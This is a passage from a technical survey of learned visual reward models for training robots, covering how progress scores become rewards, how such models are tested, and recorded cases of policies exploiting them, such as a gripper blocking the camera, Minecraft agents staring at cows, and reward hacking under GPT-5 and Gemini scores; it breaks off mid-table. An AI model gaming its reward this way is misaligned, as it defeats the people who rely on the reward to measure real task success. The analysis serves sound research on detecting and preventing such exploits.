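Suppose three steps bring a robot's hand back to where it started, and the model predicts changes in progress of +0.02, +0.02 and −0.01. Each lap then earns a reward of 0.03. In a 300-step rollout the robot can complete 100 laps and earn 3, while a full demonstration earns 1. Discounting narrows the gap, but circling still earns more. With γ at 0.99, circling forever earns about 1.01, and a demonstration of 30 equal steps earns about 0.87. TimeRewarder's separate success signal could make finishing the task earn more than circling once the agent had succeeded. Errors of 0.01 or 0.02 would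 barely show in a test of the model's average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report no policy that exploited such a loop, but they tested two versions of their model that rule out this exploit. One scored each frame relative to the first frame of the rollout, and the other scored each frame by itself. Both rewarded the difference between successive scores, and these differences sum to zero whenever the robot returns to the same image. In these experiments, both versions performed worse than TimeRewarder as training signals.

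### Rewarding the right order

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward only on the order in which a model ranks the frames, not on the level of the score or its change.

The method first trains a VLM on clips from expert videos. As in GVL, the first frame stays in place and the others are shuffled. The VLM ranks the shuffled frames, giving higher ranks to those it predicts are later, and training raises the correlation between these ranks and the true order. The VLM then stays fixed while a policy trains. Every 15 steps, it ranks the last 15 frames of the rollout, with the oldest as the fixed starting point and the other 14 shuffled. The policy's reward is the rank correlation between the VLM's ranking and the true order, averaged over two shuffles. At all other steps the reward is 0.

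If the VLM ranks four frames 1, 3, 2, 4, for example, the correlation is 0.8. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. A robot that stands still produces identical frames, which the VLM can only order by guessing, so its reward is about 0 on average. Because the reward can't exceed 1, no single image can produce an enormous reward. But the amount of progress doesn't affect the reward, so opening a drawer steadily by a centimetre can earn as much as opening it completely.

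Maksyuta and colleagues tested the method on two Game Boy games. Catrap is a puzzle game in which some levels require the player to back out of dead ends. Kirby is a longer action game, and the task was to reach the first boss. They added no task reward. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
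| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| The same, with an untrained VLM | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | Not tested |
| True success signal only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

On the puzzles, the learned reward did better than the true success signal, which gives no guidance before the first success. On Kirby, the learned reward did worse. Its correlation with success during training was only 0.13 in the best run, compared with 0.87 on Catrap level 4.

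The choice of training video had a surprisingly small effect. A VLM trained on Meta-World recordings of a simulated robot arm, and no games, gave success rates of 100%, 87% and 53% on the three puzzles and 13% on Kirby. Maksyuta and colleagues take this as evidence that the VLM learns a general sense of progress. The VLM may instead mostly reward orderly change in the picture, which happens to accompany success in Catrap. The source of the video does matter on the harder levels, since training on videos of people assembling sofas gave 100%, 7% and 20% on the puzzles.

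How often the policy received the reward also affected its success rate. On Catrap level 4, a small neural network succeeded in 27% of attempts with a reward every 15 steps, and in 100% with one reward for the whole attempt. When the policy was a VLM, the same change reduced success from 60% to 0%. Maksyuta and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of policy explore differently.

In another experiment, each episode lasted only as long as one window. The reward rose steadily but success did not, because the episodes were too short for the agent to finish the level. Success improved after the researchers started each new episode from the end of the best previous one.

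Like the level rule, a reward for every window can give an agent more reward for taking longer. An agent that completes a level in 15 steps earns at most 1, while one that spreads the same progress over 60 steps can earn up to 4. Maksyuta and colleagues report no agent that took longer for this reason, and their episodes stopped after 64 steps, which limits what an agent could gain.

The researchers tested for loops by splicing forward and reversed pieces of expert videos into a cycle that made no overall progress, then adding up the reward over the cycle. With one-second windows, the total kept rising, possibly because each window has its own starting frame, so even a drawer sliding shut can look like orderly movement away from the start. With windows of three to five seconds, the total levelled off or fell. Longer windows gave rewards near zero because forward and backward movement averaged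 out. The total rose sharply at the true finish whatever the window length. The researchers concluded that a medium window is safest, but the right length depends on how long a cycle takes, and an agent can vary that. The test used edited videos, so it doesn't show whether a policy would find such a cycle.

On robot tasks in Meta-World, Rank-Then-Act's reward alone worked better than Rank2Reward's ranking alone. Both did worse than versions that added a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Maksyuta and colleagues think this is partly because their VLM sometimes gives high scores to failed attempts whose movements look plausible. When both methods used the classifier, Rank-Then-Act did better than Rank2Reward at opening and closing a door and about as well on the other tasks.

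In Catrap, a VLM trained on a different level mistakenly gave a score of 0.66 to a character that walked into a dead end. The same kind of mismatch caused the opposite mistake in Kirby, where the character made clear progress but scored only 0.15 because the moving background disrupted the ranking. A properly trained VLM gave 0.77 to a good attempt at a Catrap level and −0.04 to a character walking back and forth. So the method can penalise aimless movement, but steady walking into a dead end looks much like progress.

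### Letting a model decide when the task is done

A success detector is a model that judges whether the task is complete. It can supply the true reward that shaping needs and also end the episode. In Robo-Dopamine, Tan, Chen and colleagues take this judgement from the progress score itself. The reward for each step is

r = completion + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where completion is 1 if Φ(s′) is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The shaping terms leave the best policy for the completion reward unchanged, as Ng and colleagues proved. But if Φ gives 0.96 to an empty pull, that pull counts as completing the task. The guarantee then protects the mistake.

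Much of the work on Robo-Dopamine therefore went into making Φ accurate. The VLM receives the instruction, images of the start and the goal, and views from several cameras before and after a change. It was trained on about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video, in which people had marked the end of each stage. Every stage gets the same share of progress however long it takes, which removes some of the distortion caused by time labels.

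The VLM outputs a relative change in progress, where a gain is a share of the progress still to be made and a loss is a share of the progress made so far. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is +50%, because it covers half of the remaining 0.4, and falling from 0.6 to 0.45 is −25%. Applying these changes one after another keeps the score between 0 and 1, but errors can build up over a long rollout. Tan, Chen and colleagues therefore average the result with two other estimates, one measured from the start image and one from the goal image.

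An optional check compares these last two estimates and keeps the score near its previous value when they disagree. In simulation, the weight on the new information was exp(−20d²), where d is the gap between the estimates divided by their average. The weight is about 0.94 for estimates of 0.72 and 0.68, and about 0.001 for estimates of 0.9 and 0.5. The check blocks many errors on unfamiliar images, but not errors that both estimates share.

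Policies trained with Robo-Dopamine succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on eight real-robot tasks, including inserting a block and capping a pen, while policies trained with a sparse reward succeeded in 68.0%. In simulation the success rates were nearly equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but Robo-Dopamine needed fewer rollouts. On the real robots, people stepped in to correct unsafe actions, which also gave the policy fewer chances to exploit the score.

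Without the shaping formula, success on three of the real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robot reached "good enough" states and stayed there. This is the most direct evidence that the conversion rule matters as well as the score. However, the shaped reward and the plain change in score differ by only (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per step, or at most 0.02 with the γ of 0.98 used on the real robot. That is a small difference to cause such a large drop, so the result may also reflect the loss of the completion reward.

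In a separate test, Robo-Dopamine's larger model judged completion fairly accurately, correctly sorting 92.8% of 180 real rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures. GPT-5 sorted 83.9% correctly and tended to mistake near misses for successes. But the test used a stricter rule than training did. It required a final score above 0.8 and an average above 0.6 over the last third of the rollout, while a single score of 0.95 was enough during training. The 92.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often the training rule gave credit for an unfinished task.

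A detector that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it mistakes one unfinished image in 1,000 for success, and that its errors are independent. Over 300 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Real errors are seldom independent. An image that triggers a false alarm once, such as one showing the wrong drawer, will probably trigger another, which helps an agent that is searching for such errors. If a false alarm also ends the episode, the rollout stops before later images can reveal the mistake.

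Whether an agent gains from ending the episode depends on the other rewards. Under the level rule, the agent stops collecting reward when it completes the task, so it has a reason to hover just below the detector's threshold. Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses this incentive. In the first table, hovering for 100 steps would then earn −10, and finishing in ten steps would earn −4.5. But a false alarm that ended the episode after the first step would be better than either, because the total would be at least −1. Rank2Reward's log p term is also never positive, because p is a probability.

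If the detector misses a real success, the robot carries on after completing the task and may push the drawer shut again. Potential-based shaping penalizes this, provided that Φ falls when the drawer closes.

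## Testing a learned reward before training on it

Every rule for turning scores into rewards depends on accurate scores, and recorded attempts make it possible to check them before a robot moves. The easiest test to run needs only successful videos. Others need failed attempts, human scores, or frame-by-frame notes on what went wrong.

### Order within a successful video

The usual test on successful videos is value-order correlation (VOC). Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced it because earlier researchers had judged progress curves by eye, which is impractical for hundreds of tasks. For n frames without ties,

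VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time.

A "clock" is a model that ignores the images and gives frame t of T a score of t/T. In the six-frame video below, the robot pulls a drawer partly open, loses its grip so that the drawer slides back, and then opens it fully.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
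| True progress | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rank by true progress | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Clock's score | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Rank by clock's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The clock's ranks match the frame numbers, so every d is 0 and its VOC is a perfect 1. A model that outputs the true progress scores lower than the clock. Its values of d are 0, 1, 1, −2, 0 and 0, which gives a VOC of 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

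*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) calculates VOC only on clean successes, without retries, to avoid penalising accurate models. Both an accurate model and a clock that tracks only elapsed time can then reach 1. *Yuheng* (2026) warns that the clock's near-perfect correlation completely hides its inability to detect failure. Most attempts in *Yuheng*'s own test set are unsuccessful (659 of 1,101).

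VOC is still useful for finding models that cannot order frames at all. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues gave their VLM one frame at a time instead of a shuffled batch, its average VOC on one robot dataset fell from 0.74 to −0.08. But poor videos may also cause a low VOC. With shuffled batches, the same VLM averaged −0.01 on the DROID collection, where many of the low-scoring recordings had badly placed cameras or an arm blocking the view.

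*RoboValue* (2026) proposes a variant called Cycle-VOC, which plays a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and Cycle-VOC averages how well the score correlates with the expected order in each half. A score that only tracks elapsed time keeps rising, so it gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, for a Cycle-VOC of 0. Another variant, Memory-VOC, uses tasks in which similar images recur at different stages.

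A simpler precaution is to report the clock's result beside every model's. Liang, Lin and colleagues did this with a predictor that always predicts rising progress. It scored higher than half of the specialised single-camera reward models on Macro-F1, which weights each class of answer equally.

### Ranking good and bad attempts

Kendall's τ measures whether a model puts different attempts at the same task in the right order. For every pair of attempts of different quality, the better one should score higher:

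τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If a failed, a partial and a successful attempt score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so τ is 1/3. The clock gives every attempt a final score of 1, so all three pairs are tied and its τ is 0.

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found a similar gap between VOC and τ in real models. They took Robometer and Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model it is based on, and trained each further on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections.

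| Model | VOC | Kendall's τ | Average final score of successes minus that of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer, without RoboFAC training | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on RoboFAC | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboFAC | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.302 |

(Their VOC uses the Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks.) A builder choosing between the first two models by VOC would pick Qwen3-VL, which gives successes and failures almost the same final score.

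The last column matters because τ depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Final scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 for the failed, partial and successful attempts give a perfect τ, but a policy trained on them would receive 98% as much reward for failing as for succeeding.

The result also depends on how an attempt's scores are reduced to one number. Liang and colleagues use the final score. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, use the average over the whole attempt, since reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from every step. Suppose one attempt scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 because the drawer opens late, and another scores 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 because it opens early and slides shut. The first has the higher final score, but the second has the higher average (0.43 against 0.33). A builder should rank attempts by the total that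 training will maximise.

An overall ranking score can also hide a kind of failure that the reward model misses. Luo and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, for which guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts at the three-drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85, but it was only 0.54 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone. These made up about 17% of the failures, and Robometer recognised most of the others easily, with an AUROC of about 0.91. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85. Adding more easy failures to the test set would raise it without improving the model.

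### Matching videos to instructions

A builder can test whether a score depends on the instruction by scoring every video with every instruction and arranging the results in a grid, called a confusion matrix. High scores should appear only on the diagonal, where the video and instruction match. The invented example below shows a model that recognises an opening drawer but not which drawer is opening.

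| Video \ instruction | Open the upper drawer | Open the middle drawer | Fold the towel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper drawer opens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Middle drawer opens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot folds towel | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Liang and colleagues summarise such a grid by taking the share of each column's total that lies on the diagonal and averaging those shares. Here the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the model scores 0.67, while the clock would score 0.33. Without the upper drawer's row and column, the model would score a perfect 1.

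The choice of tasks therefore determines which errors the grid can reveal. Robometer had the clearest diagonal of all the models in Liang and colleagues' comparison, which used randomly chosen tasks from new recordings. But it favoured the middle drawer when Luo and colleagues' instruction named the upper one. A stricter grid would use several tasks from one scene, with instructions that differ by a single word. Even that grid would reveal little about how a model scores failed attempts, because every video in it shows some task completed successfully.

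### Agreement with human scores

Calibration is the agreement between a model's scores and the correct values. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, which Lee and colleagues used for RoboReward's benchmark. It can reveal that a model ranks attempts correctly but scores them all too high. However, an error that a policy can exploit counts no more than a harmless error of the same size. In the earlier drawer example, overrating the empty pulls barely raised the average error, yet the policy that scored highest never opened the drawer.

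Some images don't contain enough information to support any score. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that always gives a confident answer can be unsafe even when its average error is low. Liang, Lin and colleagues recommend evaluating the model separately on these images, and counting it as correct if it gives no answer or leaves its estimate unchanged. Comparing its output with the true state, which the image doesn't show, would penalise the model for not guessing.

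### Three reward models against human judges

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that reward models are too generous because their training data contains too little bad behaviour. They tested three models on RoboArena's human-scored attempts.

The models were ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine. ReWiND learned from successful recordings and artificial failures made from them, and GVL this time used GPT-5. For each attempt, the researchers added up the model's scores over time. They then measured accuracy as how often the model and the evaluator agreed about which of two attempts was better. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

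The test covered 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts. On picking up and placing objects, the three models' accuracies ranged from 0.72 to 0.77. They fell to the low or middle 0.6s on turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Without ties, τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the best accuracy on tool use, 0.62, corresponds to a τ of only 0.24. The tool-use figures are also less certain because they come from 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing.

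Two recordings show errors in the models' scores. In one, made on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models gave high scores even though the instruction had explicitly ruled out the collision. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but GVL's and ReWiND's scores kept rising during the spill. VOC would not have revealed either mistake, because it favors rising scores.

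Cameras do not record force or touch, so the models may lack the information they need. Tian and colleagues argue that people recognise these failures without feeling the forces either. That is convincing for a spill or a visible collision, but evaluators present at a trial may notice things the cameras miss.

The researchers then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. They tried three versions:

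- *Written descriptions.* A language model summarised the evaluators' comments on each task into common failures, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it. This made little or no difference.
- *Descriptions with video frames.* Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on picking and placing and on pushing and pulling, where failures tend to be visually obvious.
- *Descriptions, frames and a score for each moment.* This improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one recording, the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included these scores.

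The researchers asked GVL to score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores of the worse attempt as the example. No person wrote the moment-by-moment scores, so the human contribution was small, though specific to the task. The experiment is good evidence that a few real failures help when the builder already knows how a task tends to go wrong. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has recorded yet, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the improved scores.

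### Drops and recoveries

A learned reward can rank finished attempts correctly and still give wrong scores partway through them. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores for a robot that carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's score rose during the approach and fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high. This is one example, so a builder would need many such events and a rule for judging the scores.

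*Grana* (2026) uses a rule called Down–Up. People mark when a failure starts and when the robot has recovered. To pass, the lowest score in the three seconds after the failure starts must be below both the last score before the failure and the score at the recovery. A score that only rises with time always fails this test. But any dip counts, however small, and with about one score per second, the three-second window contains only three scores. If those three and the two they are compared with were random, the lowest of the five would fall in the window 60% of the time, so a very noisy model could pass more than half of the tests.

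In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published their parcel and medicine-bottle recordings as ReSTEP, a benchmark focused on errors and recovery. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of one type of two-armed robot doing the two jobs. In the parcel job, the robot moves a parcel into position, flips it to show the label, pushes it away and returns to its starting pose. In the medicine-bottle job, it grasps a bottle, turns it so that a camera can read the code, places it in a basket and resets. People marked the stages of each job and the mistakes, which occur in 263 recordings.

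The correct progress at each frame comes from these marks. Each stage has a fixed share of the total, and progress rises evenly within it. During a mistake, progress falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. It then rises fast enough to reach the proper value by the end of the stage.

Suppose a stage raises progress from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, and a mistake lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress reaches 0.35, falls to 0.30 and climbs to 0.50 in the remaining 40 frames. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes, so progress falls very little when a bottle drops and rolls out of reach in half a second.

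ReSTEP evaluates a model by its average error and by the rank correlation between its scores and the corrected progress values. Because the correlation uses these values instead of time, it no longer penalizes a model for reporting a real setback. Two other measures concern sudden changes in slope. Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with an earlier model, SARM, which they trained on the same progress values.

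| Model | Parcels: average error | Parcels: rank correlation | Bottles: average error | Bottles: rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, using the median prediction | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

REMORA chooses the likely level nearest to its previous estimate. Using the median of its predicted levels instead barely changed the error on parcels but nearly doubled it on bottles, where mistakes are more common. SARM was nearly as accurate as REMORA on bottles and ordered the frames better, but its curves changed slope about three times as sharply. If the reward is the change in the score, each such jump gives the robot a reward or penalty that its actions don't justify.

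These results are weaker evidence about how models handle mistakes than the benchmark's purpose suggests. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings used for testing contains a mistake, and 25 of the 120 bottle recordings do. All the measures average over complete recordings, and mistakes take up few of the frames, so a model could miss most mistakes and still score well. Separate results for the marked mistakes would be more informative. Every recording also ends in success, so ReSTEP cannot be used to test whether a model gives high scores to attempts that never recover from a mistake.

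### From test results to training results

Even a model that passes all these tests may be a poor reward, because training favours whatever attempts the model overrates.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking random pairs of attempts matters less as training selects more strongly for high scores. Suppose half of a policy's attempts succeed, and the model scores every success above every failure, except for one failure in 50 that it scores above everything else. A random success then outscores a random failure 98% of the time, which is an excellent test result. But if training copies the highest-scoring of n attempts, the chance that it copies an overrated failure is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, because these failures make up 1% of all attempts. That chance is 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and over 99% for n = 500.

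A policy can also learn behaviour that the test set doesn't contain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises this problem for language models, where accuracy on a benchmark may mislead if the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also on language models, found that accuracy was related to regret after optimisation, but regret varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. For robots, Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward on the starting policy's rollouts and counting wrong-object failures separately.

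Nevertheless, reward models with better test results have often been better for training policies. Lee and colleagues saved a reward model at several stages of its training and used each version, along with the untrained model, to train policies on three simulated tasks. The reward model's accuracy and the policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.83. Liang and colleagues found that policies also learned faster on two simulated tasks when trained with the versions of Robometer that had better test results. On a real robot, Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward, which had a lower τ, raised it to 55%.

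Two other results show the same pattern. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested two reward models on about 10,000 recorded attempts from each of four groups of simulated tasks. Both models did poorly on one group, and the policy improved least there. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues used GVL's scores to weight demonstrations, the policy got worse on only two tasks, the two with an average VOC below 0.2.

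Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a weaker relationship on a real robot. They trained a policy on each of three tasks with each of five versions of Robometer, the original and four trained further on different kinds of failure. They then compared the 15 success rates with the reward models' results on 250 recorded attempts that people had scored. Success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward models' Kendall's τ and 0.24 with how well they told successes from failures, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

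These findings conflict less than they seem to. With only 15 results, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Lee and colleagues also compared reward models that ranged from untrained to fully trained, whereas most of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' models were reasonably good, and small differences are harder to detect. The 250 attempts came from two policies other than the one the robot was learning with. Training also used a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, which would have partly offset mistakes in the learned score.

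The offline tests did identify the worst reward. The original Robometer scored badly on both measures for the cup-stacking task, where it estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved. Training on that reward cut the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%.

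## Recorded cases of policies exploiting learned visual rewards

The drop from 45% to 5% on cup stacking shows that the reward did harm, but not how. The policy may have exploited the reward, meaning that training moved it towards attempts that score high but fail. Success can also fall when the score has little to do with success, because training then pushes the policy in more or less random directions.

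Scores and success rates from before and after training can distinguish exploitation of a reward from failure to learn from it. Suppose a policy starts with an average score of 0.4 and succeeds in 30% of attempts. If training raises the score to 0.9 while success falls to 5%, the policy has exploited the reward. If the score stays near 0.4 while success falls to 5%, the reward was probably too noisy or too flat to learn from. Few papers report all four numbers, and most give success rates and describe the policy's behavior in words. For example, the policies that barely moved under VIPER's likelihood reward were exploiting a real flaw in it. The cycles that raised Rank-Then-Act's reward were in edited videos that no policy produced.

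### A gripper in front of the camera

In an early case, an agent fooled people rather than a model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with DeepMind in which a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated agent and chose the one closer to the goal. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the model's output. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

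In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The evaluators could not judge depth from their single camera view. The error was in their labels, so a reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to see. The evidence is a short clip without success rates or scores, so it shows that such an exploit can happen but not how often.

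The evaluators watched the agent's own attempts and repeatedly judged its new behaviour. A reward model trained only on demonstration videos gets no feedback on the agent's behaviour.

### Classifiers trained on pictures of success

Another way to specify a task is to collect examples of the finished result and train a classifier to tell them from other states. The reward is then the classifier's estimated probability of success, or its logarithm. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) warned that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier. *SERL* (2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, explains that the search for high reward can lead to "adversarial" states, to which the classifier wrongly gives a high probability.

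Fu and colleagues tested a fixed classifier, trained on examples of success and on states that a random policy visited. They compared it with their own method, VICE, which keeps adding the states that the current policy visits as examples of failure. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the task of reaching the goal at least once.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
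| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering a point through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawling to a goal on four legs | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing a cylinder with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started 3 metres from its goal, and training with the fixed classifier left it further away than that. The policy seems to have been drawn to a false peak in the reward, but results varied widely between runs, and Fu and colleagues report only distances, without giving the classifier's scores for the failed policies or describing a particular exploit. The crawling task also used joint angles and coordinates instead of images, so only the maze and cylinder tasks were visual.

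*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to physical robots. Its classifier also learned from the policy's attempts, and a person labelled a small number of images that the system selected. If a policy exploits a classifier of this kind, it has found an image that the classifier misclassifies, which can happen even when all the labels are correct.

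### Staring at a cow in Minecraft

MineCLIP is a version of the image-and-caption model CLIP, trained further on Minecraft videos from YouTube. Its score measures how well the last 16 frames of play match a written task. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) tracks the score through one episode in which an agent walked up to a cow to milk it. The score fell from 0.856 at frame 25, when the cow was still some way off, to 0.574 at frame 35. It was 0.600 at frame 45, when the agent was closest.

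Agents trained on the MineCLIP score tended to stand at a distance and stare at the target. This hurts performance most in hunting tasks, because an animal runs away once hit and the agent has to chase it to hit it again. Jiang and Lu compared MineCLIP with their own "focal" reward, which increases as the target fills more of the picture and gives the most weight to the centre of the view. The table gives success rates over four training runs.

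| Task | MineCLIP score | True success signal only | Focal reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt a cow | 3.8% | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| Hunt a sheep | 5.3% | 2.5% | 68.8% |
| Hunt a pig | 2.3% | 0.5% | 58.3% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 0.5% | 29.5% |

MineCLIP may have scored the video correctly, since it was trained to match videos to words and a cow in the distance does match "hunt a cow". The fault is in the label, because that match is a poor measure of progress. The agent received the score at every step, so it could keep collecting reward by standing still. The evidence is limited, however, because the gap between score and progress comes from three frames of one episode, and agents with no learned reward hunted about as badly.

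With two cows nearby and no extra weight on the centre of the view, success under the focal reward fell from 67.0% to 14.5%. Jiang and Lu suspect that the agent kept both cows in view to fill more of the picture and so approached neither.

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses a different method to limit the reward an agent can get by staring. Its agents receive MineCLIP reward only when the score reaches a new high for the episode, plus a reward of 1 for obtaining the target item. An agent that stands still soon stops receiving reward. But when the score is highest from far away, the rule gives no MineCLIP reward for coming closer. In the milking episode, the first of the three scores was the highest, so walking the rest of the way to the cow might have earned nothing.

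### How SOLE-R1 scores a video

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic record of policies exploiting rewards from current VLMs. They wanted a reward model good enough to be the only source of reward, without the separate success signal that TimeRewarder and many other methods rely on.

At each step, SOLE-R1 receives the written goal, the first image of the attempt, a few recent images and its own previous estimate. It writes a short passage about what has changed, whether the change helped and what remains to be done. Then it gives a progress estimate p between −100 and 100. The reward is

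r = ψ × clip(p, −c, c),

where c caps the estimate and ψ sets the scale. This is the level rule, under which hovering near the goal can earn more than finishing. On the real robot, however, every attempt lasted 20 steps, so a robot that finished early could keep collecting the highest reward. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping and found that the plain level was sufficient.

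SOLE-R1 is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model that the larger version of RoboReward also uses. Its further training included 1.2 million written explanations drawn from 41,000 videos, and much of the work went into training it on failures.

In simulation, the researchers took expert demonstrations and inserted random actions at different points. Some of the resulting attempts ended there, while others recovered. The failures therefore ranged from a gripper that never approached the object to one that dropped it just before the end. The simulator supplied the progress labels, based on

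y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to its goal).

Progress is the share of the initial y that the robot has removed, if y starts at its highest and ends at zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper starts 30 cm from a drawer handle, the drawer has 20 cm to travel and β is 0.5. Then y starts at 25. It is 10 when the gripper reaches the handle, so the label is 0.6 with the drawer still shut. (The published formula rescales y over each attempt. Taken literally, it would give full progress to the closest moment of a failed attempt, so the range presumably comes from the complete demonstration.)

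Real videos have no record of distances, so the researchers used time labels. They played some stretches backwards with falling labels, much as Robometer's developers did. A VLM then wrote an explanation to fit each label.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate the explanations and the numbers that followed them. Because the number is a tiny part of each answer, this stage trained its accuracy only weakly. In the second stage, the model produced several answers to each question and received a reward of up to 0.5 for correct formatting and up to 1.5 for accuracy. The accuracy reward shrank exponentially as the error grew. Policies trained with the finished model solved more tasks than policies trained with the first-stage version.

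### Forty tasks from random starts

Schroeder and colleagues tested the model on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot arm. The tasks included opening windows, sliding a puck into a net, turning a stove on and pushing a can up to a cube. Every policy began with random actions, without demonstrations or a success signal, and its only reward was the model's score. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if it met the task's true success condition at any moment, so briefly lifting a can was enough.

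Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. Specialised reward models that write no explanation, including Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND, led to almost no success outside Meta-World, where policies trained with those three passed 40% on four tasks.

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced SOLE-R1, though it did make some effort to get good results from the competing models. It tested several prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini on ten easy tasks and kept the best, which used an external camera and only the current and previous images. Adding the wrist camera made results worse, and the models sometimes reported several robots in the scene. But the prompts also limited both models to a few sentences of reasoning. On the real robot, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave scores for only half the frames because they were slow. In a speed test,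 they took eight or nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1.

Robometer's near-total failure here seems at odds with its success on a real robot in its developers' tests. The most likely explanation is the starting policy. The developers improved a policy that already succeeded in a fifth of its attempts. A random policy spends most of its early practice moving the arm aimlessly, and a score trained mostly on purposeful behaviour provides little useful guidance for such movements.

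SOLE-R1 also performed less well when training started from a pretrained policy and the instruction was ambiguous. In a cluttered scene, its rewards raised success from 2% to a median of 12% on a task where a sparse reward did not help.

### What happened under GPT-5 and Gemini

For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the final policy's "perceived success" with its true success. Perceived success is the highest progress estimate in an attempt, averaged over attempts, and true success is the same calculation with the ground-truth reward. They call a failure reward hacking if perceived success is high and true success is low. If both are low, they call it signal-limited, meaning the progress estimates were too flat or noisy to guide learning.

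The researchers watched 100 attempts and assigned each failure a main cause. Most failures under GPT-5 and the Gemini models were due to reward hacking, while most under SOLE-R1 were signal-limited.

| Main cause of the wrong score | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
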